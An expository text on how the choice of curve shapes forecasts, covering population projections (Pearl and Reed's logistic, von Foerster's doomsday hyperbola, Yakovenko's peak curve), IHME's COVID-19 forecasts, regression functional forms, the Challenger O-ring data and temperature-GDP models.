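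A logistic curve adds a ceiling, K, to exponential growth by multiplying the growth rate by 1 − y/K. While y is small, this factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the factor and growth both approach zero. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, time m, when y is half of K, and the slowdown afterward mirrors the acceleration before it.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the level. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve becomes infinite at the date t*. The hyperbola in the table doubles by time 5, doubles again by time 7.5 and has no value from time 10 on. No population or economy can become infinite, so a hyperbola must fail before t*, although it may describe the data very well until then. People who forecast the length of tasks that AI models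 can complete face a related choice between an exponential and a faster curve.

An exponential trend becomes a straight line when the forecaster plots ln(y) against time, a hyperbola when they plot 1/y, and a logistic when they plot ln(y/(K − y)). Formal tests for curvature quantify what these graphs show. The logistic graph requires a value for K, which is usually what the forecaster wants to know.

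### The population of the United States

Forecasters have applied most of these curves to the American population. *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve* (Pflaumer, 2012) describes a 1775 calculation by the Harvard professor Edward Wigglesworth, who had observed that the colonies' population doubled about every 25 years. At that rate, a population of 2.5 million in 1775 would have reached 640 million in 1975. The actual figure was below 220 million, because the percentage growth rate fell.

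In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed published a logistic curve based on the 13 census counts from 1790 to 1910. The version that Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared with later counts is

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.03133x))

where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The population can therefore never exceed 197.27 million. The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 and close to the ten others.

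James Stevens, a physicist at the University of Maine, had published a quadratic in *Popular Science Monthly* around 1910. To isolate the effect of the functional form, the table below instead uses a quadratic fitted by least squares to the same 13 counts as the logistic. Its equation is 23.48 + 7.098d + 0.6873d², where d is the number of decades after 1850. All figures are in millions.

| Census | Count | Logistic (1790–1910 data) | Quadratic (1790–1910 data) |
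|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.8 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 124.3 |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | 143.0 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 163.2 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 184.7 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 207.6 |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 | 231.9 |
| 1990 | 248.7 | 180.4 | 257.6 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 284.6 |

The counts from 1950 include Alaska and Hawaii, but the difference is too small to matter here. The logistic looked like the better choice for 30 years, but from 1960 the quadratic was far closer. The logistic was off by less than half a million in 1930 and by under 3 million in 1950, when the quadratic was off by 12 million. Stevens's curve ran slightly higher than the quadratic, at 287.8 million for 2000. It was less accurate than the logistic at every census from 1920 to 1950 and more accurate from 1960 onwards.

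Choosing between the curves by in-sample fit would have led to the wrong choice. Over the 13 censuses up to 1910, the logistic's typical error (the root of its mean squared residual) is 0.46 million, compared with 0.97 million for the quadratic. The first few out-of-sample checks did not help either, since someone comparing the two in 1950 would have had good reason to keep the logistic.

The quadratic succeeded, but it isn't a sound theory of population. It has no ceiling, and Stevens's version reaches 10.1 billion Americans in the year 3000. It also implies about 361 million people in mid-2026, about 5% more than the 342.6 million in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). But over the twentieth century the country added people at a pace that rose on average, if unevenly, and a quadratic happens to describe that. Under the logistic, the annual increase had to shrink from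 about 1914, the midpoint of the curve. The increase did shrink during the 1930s, but the birth rate recovered after the Second World War, and the population passed the logistic's ceiling in the 1960s.

Pearl and Reed had said that their curve would hold only as long as no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" occurred in the climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions of earlier growth, and that they would derive a new curve if evidence of such a change appeared. This condition gives users of the forecast little protection. Nobody knows in advance whether economic and social conditions will stay the same for ninety years, and a forecaster can usually identify a change only from the forecast's failure.

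Pearl and colleagues kept their promise to refit the curve. When the 1940 count came in 3.7% below it, they estimated a second logistic on all 16 censuses from 1790 to 1940. The new ceiling was 184 million, 13 million lower than the first, and the typical error across the 16 counts fell from 1.37 million to 0.88 million. But the second curve's forecast for 2000 was 174.3 million, even further from the actual population than the first curve's. They had treated a decade of depression as evidence about the country's final size. They declined to say which curve would do better in 1950 and wrote that they could not yet tell a minor fluctuation from a new trend.

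Another century of data narrows the choice only somewhat. Pflaumer fitted five curves to the 23 censuses from 1790 to 2010. One was the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped relative of the logistic whose percentage growth rate falls by a constant proportion each period. It is steepest at 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. These are the forecasts, in millions.

| Curve | 2050 | 99% prediction interval for 2050 | 2100 |
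|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 385 | 347–423 | 444 |
| Gompertz | 425 | 401–449 | 579 |
| Quadratic | 431 | 418–444 | 618 |
| Cubic | 444 | 424–464 | 656 |
| Exponential | 566 | 494–638 | 1,119 |

The intervals for the logistic and the exponential don't overlap even at the 99% level. Pflaumer excluded both because the observed growth rate fell from about 3% a year in the early decades to below 1% in the last ones. He judged that the exponential would overestimate future growth and the logistic would underestimate it. The other three curves agree fairly well for 2050, and the Census Bureau's projection of 439 million, made in 2008 from births, deaths and migration, falls within their range. By 2100 the three curves are 77 million apart. Comparing growth rates is a sensible way to rule out a curve, and here it removed most of the disagreement at a 40-year horizon.

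### World population and the hyperbola

Pearl and Reed assumed a limit that did not hold. Forty years later, in *Doomsday* (1960), three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, made a forecast with no limit. They began with the usual argument for a logistic curve, that animals in a finite environment compete, so growth per head falls as their numbers rise. They proposed that humans differ because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would be better at overcoming hazards and its growth rate would rise with its size.

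They made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population, N^(1/k). Solving that equation gives

N = A / (t* − t)^k

where N is the population and A, k and t* are constants. With k = 1 this is the hyperbola. They collected 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ and estimated the constants by least squares. The results were t* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and A = 1.79 × 10¹¹. The formula's typical deviation from the estimates was about 7%, over a period in which the population grew more than tenfold.

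Mid-November is 0.87 of the way through a year, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke and points to the margin of five and a half years.

Von Foerster and colleagues defended the extrapolation on two grounds. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimate seemed to be converging. They also noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. But that 4% is a share of the years since year zero, which is the wrong measure for this curve. The population doubled about five times over the whole span of the formula's data, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the extrapolated 4%.

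The table gives the formula's value for the middle of each year beside the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For three decades the population was larger than the formula implied. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, who lists the replies to the 1960 article in *Papers on World Population*, published a follow-up in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to the historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says the population stopped tracking the formula closely earlier, in the late 1970s, and notes that conventional demographic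 forecasts had repeatedly been too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The hyperbola was therefore more accurate than the demographers' forecasts for a while, as the logistic was more accurate than the quadratic.

The formula's error showed up much earlier in growth rates than in population totals. The formula implies that percentage growth keeps rising, to about 2.1% a year in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*) and was below 2% in both 1980 and 1990. The formula's totals still looked right for another quarter of a century because the actual population started above the curve and a large population changes slowly. By 2016 the formula implied that the population would double in five years, and by the end of 2025, in six months.

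The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, based on a figure TechSpot published in October. The U.S. Census Bureau, whose estimates are slightly lower, gave 8.2 billion for July.

Von Foerster's defenders say he never meant the date as a real forecast. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha recalls discussing the 1960 article with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for acting on population growth. Rocha was replying to a 2026 article in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, which he thought had missed the joke. The 1960 text largely supports Rocha's reading, since it ends by calling for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would roughly halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just above two children.

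Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the engineers discussed lower fertility at length in the article and doubted only that it would be easy to achieve. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. The fall they recommended happened mostly without the taxes and legislation they mentioned, and it ended the trend they had extrapolated.

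The hyperbola has held up better as a description of the distant past. According to TechSpot, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that faster-than-exponential growth helped explain population history over roughly a million years. Adding figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth, and those few recent points strongly affect the result because they include the largest populations. The early figures are also rough estimates based on sparse archaeology and assumptions about technology and land use, so their agreement with a smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks.

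### A new curve with a peak in 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko recently repaired the hyperbola instead of abandoning it. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted one divided by the population against time, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Between about 1800 and 2000 the points fall close to a straight line that would reach zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. He therefore replaced the hyperbola with

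N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

with C = 2.63 × 10¹¹ and τ = 32 years. When 2030 is far off, τ hardly matters and the formula is a hyperbola. Near 2030 it dominates, and the population reaches a maximum of C/τ, or about 8.23 billion. After 2030 the curve falls exactly as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

The fit from 1700 to 2023 is very close, but it depends on two choices that the data support only weakly. The first is 2030 as the date when the population becomes infinite. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier fitted data up to 2000 with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, using exponents k of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, reports a reasonably good fit with a date around 2100 and k = 1.17. Yakovenko accepts that the later dates give decent fits up to 2000, but he rejects 2040 and 2050 because his formula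 cannot match the years since 2000 with those dates, whatever the value of τ.

That argument depends on the second choice, the shape of the bend. In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed another shape, in which growth peaks at the critical date and the population then levels off without declining. Yakovenko rules this out because the annual increase peaked around 2000, too early for a critical date of 2030. But that date comes from his own fit. With a differently shaped curve, the critical date could be later, and the population could peak later or not at all.

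The formula can soon be tested. It gives 8.18 billion people for mid-2026, about 50 million below its peak. The U.S. Census Bureau projects average growth of some 60 million a year from 2026 to 2039, and one year of growth at that pace would exceed the gap. The later part of the curve is less plausible still. For the population to fall from 8.23 to 5.82 billion in 32 years, deaths would have to exceed births by 75 million a year on average. About 60 million people now die each year, so births would have to nearly cease or deaths would have to rise enormously. Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two later and considers that delay tiny on the scale of history, but it is large for anyone planning schools or pensions.

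Demographers instead use the *cohort-component* method, which tracks people by age and sex. They start with the number of people in each age group and apply death rates to find how many survive to the next period. Then they multiply the number of women of childbearing age by birth rates to get the number of new children, add or subtract migrants, and repeat. A population with many young people keeps growing for decades after families become small, because its many girls grow up and have children. The cohort-component method captures this effect, while a curve fitted to total population does not.

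The United Nations' 2024 revision projects that world population will peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The U.S. Census Bureau's 2026 figures show 10 billion people by 2060 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. For the early 2060s, these projections from births and deaths are more than 4 billion above Yakovenko's curve.

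These projections also depend on choices that the data do not determine, mainly about how far fertility will fall. The UN's 2019 revision projected a population of 10.9 billion in 2100, still growing. The 2022 revision projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086. Yakovenko expects further downward revisions, and they may well come, since fertility has dropped from over five children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3. A forecaster who has to assume future birth rates faces the same problem as the cranberry growers with their February temperatures. But a birth rate is easier to reason about than a constant such as τ, because a demographer can ask whether one child per woman worldwide is likely by 2040 and check the answer against countries that have already gone that low.

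### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Pearl and Reed's population ceiling was too low by at least 145 million people, even though their curve matched 120 years of population counts. The error comes from the mathematics of the logistic curve, and the same problem affects any forecast of where growth will stop.

Let E be the exponential that the logistic follows at the very beginning, E = Ke^(r(t − m)). The logistic can then be rewritten as

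y = E / (1 + E/K)

Therefore y/E = 1 − y/K, which means the logistic lies below its early exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 5% at 5%. If the data contain errors of a few percent, as most estimates of population or disease do, a forecaster cannot tell a logistic from an exponential using the early part of the curve.

Early data do determine E, which depends on K and m only through the product Ke^(−rm). Multiplying K by ten leaves E unchanged if the midpoint m moves later by ln(10)/r, which at r = 0.03, or 3% a year, is 2.303/0.03, about 77 years. So early data cannot distinguish a low ceiling from one ten times higher that arrives 77 years later. The table shows two such curves, which at first both follow an exponential that starts at 10 and grows at 3% a year.

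| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| 100 | 167 | 197 |
| 150 | 474 | 826 |
| 200 | 801 | 2,875 |

After 50 years the curves are 4% apart, but a forecaster would have trouble detecting even that gap. The growth rate r also has to be estimated, and lowering it from 3% to about 2.94% on the higher curve hides most of the difference. After 100 years the gap is easier to see, but by then the lower curve is only 54 years from its midpoint. A forecaster can therefore detect the ceiling at about the time the slowdown becomes obvious.

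Even when the data include a slowdown in growth, the projected ceiling depends on the family of curves. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so if the annual increase has just stopped rising, the final level will be twice the present one. With a Gompertz curve, it will be 2.7 times the present one. Pearl and Reed's data ended in 1910, when the American population was 47% of their estimated ceiling. Pflaumer fitted a Gompertz curve to the same period and got a ceiling of 1,884 million, almost ten times as high. The Gompertz curve overshoots the 2000 census by roughly a fifth, while the logistic undershoots it by a third.

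His Gompertz estimates also show how badly the ceiling jumps about as observations accumulate.

| Data used | Estimated ceiling, millions |
|---|---|
| 1790–1890 | 11,961 |
| 1790–1910 | 1,884 |
| 1790–1930 | 707 |
| 1790–1950 | 411 |
| 1790–1970 | 829 |
| 1790–1990 | 1,014 |
| 1790–2010 | 1,370 |

In 1950 the estimated ceiling was 411 million with a t-ratio of 8.4, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 300 to 520 million. By 2010 the estimate was 1,370 million. The standard error covers only parameter uncertainty, so the 1950 standard error could not reflect later changes in births and immigration, including the end of the baby boom. By contrast, the ceiling estimated from the 1790–1890 data has a t-ratio of 0.9, which does show that those data contained almost no information about it.

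Forecasts a decade or two ahead are affected much less than the estimated ceilings, since curves with very different ceilings can stay close together for a long time. Someone who needs the ceiling usually has to find it outside the series, for example in the number of people who could ever buy a product or catch a disease.

### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

The ceiling problem had practical consequences in the spring of 2020. On 26 March, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for every American state. Hospitals needed to know how many beds and ventilators to prepare, and the White House cited the forecasts.

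IHME's first model described cumulative deaths with an S-shaped curve, the Gaussian error function. The curve's three parameters set the final total, the date of the peak and the speed of the rise. Daily deaths under this model follow a bell curve, so they fall after the peak as fast as they rose before it.

A bell curve's percentage growth rate falls by the same amount every day, so a small change in growth is enough to produce a complete forecast. If daily deaths are growing by 30% a day and ten days later by 20%, the rate is dropping by one percentage point a day and will reach zero, the peak, in another 20 days. Twenty days after that, daily deaths will be falling by 20% a day. The forecast for the whole second half of the epidemic follows from two noisy growth rates and the assumption of symmetry. IHME also used data from places where deaths had already peaked, at first mainly Wuhan,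 which had imposed a far stricter lockdown than any American state.

Nicholas Jewell, Joseph Lewnard and Britta Jewell (2020) objected in *Caution Warranted*, an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, that the model had no basis in how the disease spreads, and that its precise-looking results for the whole epidemic could mislead people desperate for certainty. The idea that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically goes back to the nineteenth-century statistician William Farr. Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir used it in 1990 to project a total of about 200,000 AIDS cases in the United States, but the country had recorded half a million by 1995.

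On 26 March 2020, IHME forecast about 81,000 American deaths from COVID-19 by early August, and on 8 April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000. The total passed 60,000 before the end of April, with well over a thousand people still dying each day. Daily deaths were falling much more slowly than they had risen, because the restrictions had reduced transmission only to about the level at which each case leads to one more.

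Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared the forecasts for individual states with the deaths reported the next day. With the first version of the model, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval as much as 70% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Later versions captured more of the outcomes, mainly because their intervals were wider. Their central forecasts were no more accurate. The curve's symmetric decline can't explain the failures one day ahead, because it matters only after the peak. These failures suggest that IHME had also understated the noise in daily counts, so the curve's shape explains only part of the poor record.

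IHME changed the model twice. In April it replaced the single bell curve with a weighted combination of several, which allowed a longer, flatter peak. On 4 May it added a transmission model that divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and in which the rate of new infections depends on factors such as how much people move about. The forecast of deaths by early August rose from about 72,000 to about 134,000. Some of that increase came from states relaxing their restrictions and some from the new functional form. The actual figure was above 150,000.

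The transmission model dropped the assumption that deaths must fall in the same way they rose, and the number of people left to infect set its upper limit. It also needed forecasts of its predictors, especially of how much people would move and meet over the following three months, and an assumption about how strongly infections would respond.

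## Choosing how the outcome responds to a predictor

Any forecast that uses a predictor, as IHME's transmission model does, must assume both the shape and the strength of the outcome's response to it. As with trends over time, the choice of shape matters mostly beyond the range of the data.

### Shapes that agree inside the data

Suppose an electricity company finds that households with annual incomes of 20, 30 and 40 thousand use an average of 100, 128 and 150 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. Incomes are rising, and the company wants to forecast use at incomes of 80 and 120 thousand. Each curve in the table is a function of x, income in thousands, and matches the observations at 20 and 40 exactly.

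| Shape | Electricity use | At 30 | At 80 | At 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50 + 2.5x | 125 | 250 | 350 |
| Logarithm of income | 100 + 72.1 ln(x/20) | 129 | 200 | 229 |
| Logarithms of income and use | 100 (x/20)^0.585 | 127 | 225 | 285 |
| Logarithm of use only | 100 × 1.5^((x − 20)/20) | 122 | 338 | 759 |
| Quadratic | 100 + 3.1(x − 20) − 0.03(x − 20)² | 128 | 178 | 110 |
| Threshold | 100 + 2.8(x − 20), up to 150 | 128 | 150 | 150 |
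| Natural cubic spline | cubic pieces, then a line | 128 | 232 | 314 |

At an income of 30, the curves range from 122 to 129, a difference that ordinary variation between households could easily hide. At an income of 120, they range from 110 to 759.

With a straight line, each extra thousand of income adds 2.5 kWh to predicted electricity use, however rich the household. With the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds 50 kWh, so an extra thousand adds less at higher incomes. With logarithms of both variables, a household with 1% more income uses about 0.6% more electricity at any income. Economists call this ratio of 0.6 the *elasticity*. With the logarithm of electricity use only, each extra thousand raises use by about 2%, and the increases compound.

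A quadratic always has a turning point. Here the increase from 30 to 40 was a little smaller than the increase from 20 to 30, so the fitted curve peaks at an income of about 72. Predicted use then falls at an increasing rate and reaches zero at about 149. If the second increase had been slightly larger than the first, the curve would have risen more and more steeply. A quadratic is a reasonable choice when the turning point lies inside the data, as it might for electricity use and temperature, since people need power for both heating and cooling. A turning point outside the data comes from the formula, not from observation.

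A threshold is a value of the predictor at which the response changes. In the table, use rises by 2.8 kWh per thousand of income until income reaches about 38, then stays constant. Only the observation at 40 supports this leveling off. If the true threshold were 60, a forecaster could not detect it from these data, just as one could not detect a ceiling from early population counts.

A *spline* smoothly joins short curves, usually cubics, at points called knots. It can follow almost any smooth pattern, so it is useful within the range of the data. A natural cubic spline continues as a straight line past the last knot, here with a slope of 2.05, so its long-range forecast depends on the slope at the edge of the data. An ordinary cubic spline extends its last cubic piece, which can rise or fall steeply.

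In a comment published with Draper's paper, the statistician John Pratt argued that forecasters should allow for alternatives such as a quadratic term or a transformation chosen from a family. Either one adds only one parameter per predictor. He wrote that in extrapolation, acknowledging uncertainty is far more important than keeping the model simple.

With two predictors, the forecaster also has to decide whether the effect of one depends on the other. An *interaction* term allows for this:

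y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

With an interaction term, the effect of one more unit of x₁ is β₁ + β₃x₂. Suppose a household uses 200 kWh in a normal month, a heatwave adds 80, and a high income adds 100. If the effects add up, a rich household in a heatwave uses 380 kWh. If they multiply, as they do in a model of the logarithm of use, it uses 200 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 420 kWh. An interaction term could produce either figure or a very different one, but the company can estimate its coefficient only if some rich households have already lived through a heatwave. Otherwise, the forecast is an extrapolation, which is easy to miss because income and temperature are each within their past ranges.

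### Forecasting the logarithm of the outcome

A forecaster who models the logarithm of the outcome has to convert the result back. Suppose the model is

ln y = a + bx + ε

where ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Exponentiating the fitted value, e^(a + bx), gives the median of y, because ε is equally likely to be positive or negative. The mean is higher. An error of +0.5 multiplies the outcome by 1.65 and an error of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.61, and those two numbers average 1.13. For normal errors, the exact relation is

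mean = median × e^(s²/2)

The factor is 1.005 when s = 0.1, 1.13 when s = 0.5 and 1.65 when s = 1.

Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose of the forecast. If the company's model gives a median of 225 kWh a month at an income of 80, and s is 0.5, the mean is 255 kWh. The median fairly describes a typical household, but a company planning power stations needs the total, and therefore the mean. For 10,000 such households, using the median would give a total of 2.25 million kWh a month, 12% below the 2.55 million given by the mean.

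Errors are often not normal, and in 1983 Naihua Duan proposed a correction, the *smearing estimate*, that does not assume they are. The forecaster exponentiates each residual from the logarithmic model, averages the results, and multiplies the median forecast by that average. For example, residuals of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 become 0.55, 0.82, 1.11 and 2.01, which average 1.12. In a small sample, one large residual can dominate the average. The method also assumes that the errors have the same spread at every value of the predictor. If s rises from 0.3 among poor households to 0.7 among rich ones, the normal formula's factor rises from 1.05 to 1.28, and a single correction will be too large for the poor and too small for the rich.

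A related choice is whether a predictor changes the outcome's level or its growth rate, which greatly affects forecasts of economic loss from warming.

### Forecasting whether something will happen

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the forecast is a probability, p. A straight line can go below 0 or above 1, so forecasters usually apply the line to a transformed probability, g(p) = a + bx. The transformation g is called a *link function*, and three are common:

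- The *logit* is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.
- The *probit* is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.
- The *complementary log-log* is ln(−ln(1 − p)). It fits cases where an event occurs if at least one of many independent mishaps does.

The table compares the links, with a and b chosen so that each link gives a probability of 25% at x = −1 and 75% at x = 1.

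| x | Logit | Probit | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.14% | 0.003% | 0.56% |
| −4 | 1.2% | 0.35% | 2.7% |
| −2 | 10% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 90% | 91.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

When x is between −2 and 2, the probabilities from the three links never differ by more than about five percentage points. At x = −6, the event has a chance of about 1 in 180 with the complementary log-log, 1 in 730 with the logit and 1 in 39,000 with the probit. Forecasts of rare disasters depend on this part of the curve. Telling the logit from the probit would take thousands of observations near x = −6, enough to estimate the probability directly with little need for a model.

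### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Dixon's *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster* describes how hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber O-rings were too cold to seal it. The two boosters had six such joints in total, each with a primary and a secondary O-ring.

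The evening before, engineers and managers had argued for three hours about the forecast temperature of 31°F. None of the 23 earlier flights with usable records had launched below 53°F. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the discussion by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who published a statistical analysis of the accident in 1989. The participants looked at a chart of temperature against the number of damage incidents for only the seven flights with damage. It showed three incidents at 53°F, two at 75°F and one on each of the flights in between. The points formed a U, and the participants concluded that past flights provided no evidence of a temperature effect. Some engineers still wanted to wait for at least 53°F, but Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended launching.

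The chart left out the 16 flights without damage because people thought they contained no information about the effect of temperature. All 16 had launched at 66°F or above. A case study from Montana State University fits a straight line with and without them. The number of incidents falls by 0.025 per degree on the seven damaged flights (p = 0.57) and by 0.063 per degree on all 23 flights (p = 0.005). The damaged flights alone can show only whether cold made damage worse once it occurred, so estimating the chance of damage also requires the flights without any.

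Even when all the flights are included, the forecast depends on what counts as damage. Of the 138 joints on the 23 flights, seven had an eroded primary ring. On the 75°F flight, gas also blew past two rings without eroding them, which brings the total to nine damaged joints. The chart showed ten incidents. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* notes that two textbooks give different figures, apparently because they count slightly different things.

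At 31°F, a Stanford University logit model with temperature as its only predictor gives each joint an 82% chance of damage when estimated on the nine damaged joints. With only the seven eroded joints, the chance is about 95%, because leaving out the two incidents at 75°F makes the temperature effect steeper.

A third version of the outcome is whether a flight had any damage. The coefficients from University of Washington then imply a 99.96% probability of damage at 31°F. Dixon found nearly the same probability using 24 flights, including one whose boosters were lost at sea, which Dixon counted as undamaged. Dixon calls this the probability that a seal will fail, but the model forecasts damage to at least one joint, and all seven damaged flights had returned safely.

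### Six specifications for one launch

A straight line is a poor model for these data, since the Montana line forecasts a negative number of incidents above about 76°F. Most analysts used a logit instead. National Academies Press' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written to help NASA rank its risks, estimates

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 7.8 − 0.17t + 0.0024s

where p is the probability that a joint's primary ring erodes, t is the temperature in °F and s is the pressure of a leak test. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant. At 31°F and a test pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, p is 0.95, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley left out pressure and obtained the same interval, with a median of 0.95.

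Draper thought this interval was too narrow, because it was about as informative as testing three joints at 31°F, and nobody had launched at anything near that temperature. He refitted the data with different link functions and predictors.

| Specification | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
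| Logit, temperature | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Logit, temperature and pressure | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Logit, quadratic in temperature | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Apart from the last, these models gave almost identical curves over the observed temperatures. Draper started with equal probabilities for all six specifications. After he took the data into account, each of the three links with temperature alone had a probability between 28% and 30%, so the data could not distinguish them. The quadratic's probability fell to 6%, and its forecast is close to useless. There were no flights below 53°F to constrain the curve, so it could rise or turn back down on the way to 31°F, and most of the forecast's probability lies near 0 or 1.

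The specification with no temperature effect, which some people in the launch discussion favored, has the smallest standard deviation in the table. It was also the only one the data clearly contradicted, and its probability fell to 0.5%.

In every specification with a temperature effect, erosion was far more likely at 31°F than on earlier flights, when only 5% of joints had eroded. The figure of 0.95 and the lower limit of 0.5 depended on the specification. When Draper averaged the six models, the 90% interval widened to between 0.33 and 1. Michael Lavine obtained the same range in 1991 while assuming only that joints erode independently and that cold never makes erosion less likely. The lower limit matches the fraction of joints that eroded on the coldest earlier flight, two of six at 53°F. Pratt thought almost nothing could be learned from the data about 31°F except that, if cold does not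 reduce erosion, the probability is at least 10% or so.

Despite this uncertainty, someone who would accept only a small risk should have postponed the launch, because the risk was large even at the low end of Draper's interval.

The probability of losing the shuttle is harder to estimate, because erosion was only the first step. In the National Academies Press analysis, gas also had to blow past the eroded ring (29% of cases), the secondary ring had to erode (also 29%), and then it had to fail. That last step had not happened on any earlier flight. The chance of at least one joint failing at 31°F was about 5% if the last step had a probability of 10%, about 11% if it was 25%, and about 39% if it was 100%.

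Whether the model includes a temperature effect changes the forecast more than the shape of that effect does. With the last step kept at 25% and Draper's mean probabilities of erosion, the risk is about 12% with the complementary log-log model, 7% with the quadratic, and 0.6% with no temperature effect. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the risk at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

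In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (2008), Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz call the extrapolation from 53°F to 31°F the crux of the problem. More flights in warm weather would not have solved it. Lavine pointed out that with enough data above 53°F, Draper's method would settle on one model and one set of coefficients, and its uncertainty about 31°F would shrink to zero even with no cold launches. Draper agreed that forecasters need a finer range of alternative models as data accumulate. He also said the engineers had lacked sufficiently relevant studies of how rubber O-rings lose resilience between 53°F and 31°F.

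## Forecasts of economic loss from warming

Economists who forecast the cost of warming must rely on past records because they cannot run experiments on national economies. Theory does not determine which predictors or functional form they should use. From nearly the same data, they have obtained forecasts for 2100 that range from heavy losses to large gains.

Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet for journalists, lists the ways warming affects an economy, including damaged infrastructure, poor harvests, illness, lower productivity in the heat and broken supply chains, along with benefits such as lower heating bills. One way to forecast the loss is to estimate each effect and add them up. *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) reports that most such forecasts put the loss at a few percent of world output for a few degrees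 of warming. Another way is to relate temperature directly to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year.

### Learning from warm and cool years

The obvious comparison is between hot and cold countries. National income per head is about 8.5% lower for each additional degree Celsius, as Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, recall from their earlier work. But hot countries also differ from cold ones in their history and institutions, so the figure may mostly reflect omitted variables. Economists therefore compare each country with itself in warmer and cooler years, using an equation of this kind:

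growth = f(T) + country constant + year constant + country trend + error

Here growth is the yearly change in the logarithm of GDP per head, T is the country's average temperature that year, and f is the functional form. The country constant absorbs whatever stays fixed in a country, such as its geography. The year constant absorbs shocks that affect every country at once, such as a jump in the oil price. Some economists use a separate year constant for each region of the world. The country trend absorbs slow changes in a country's growth rate, such as those that follow political reform.

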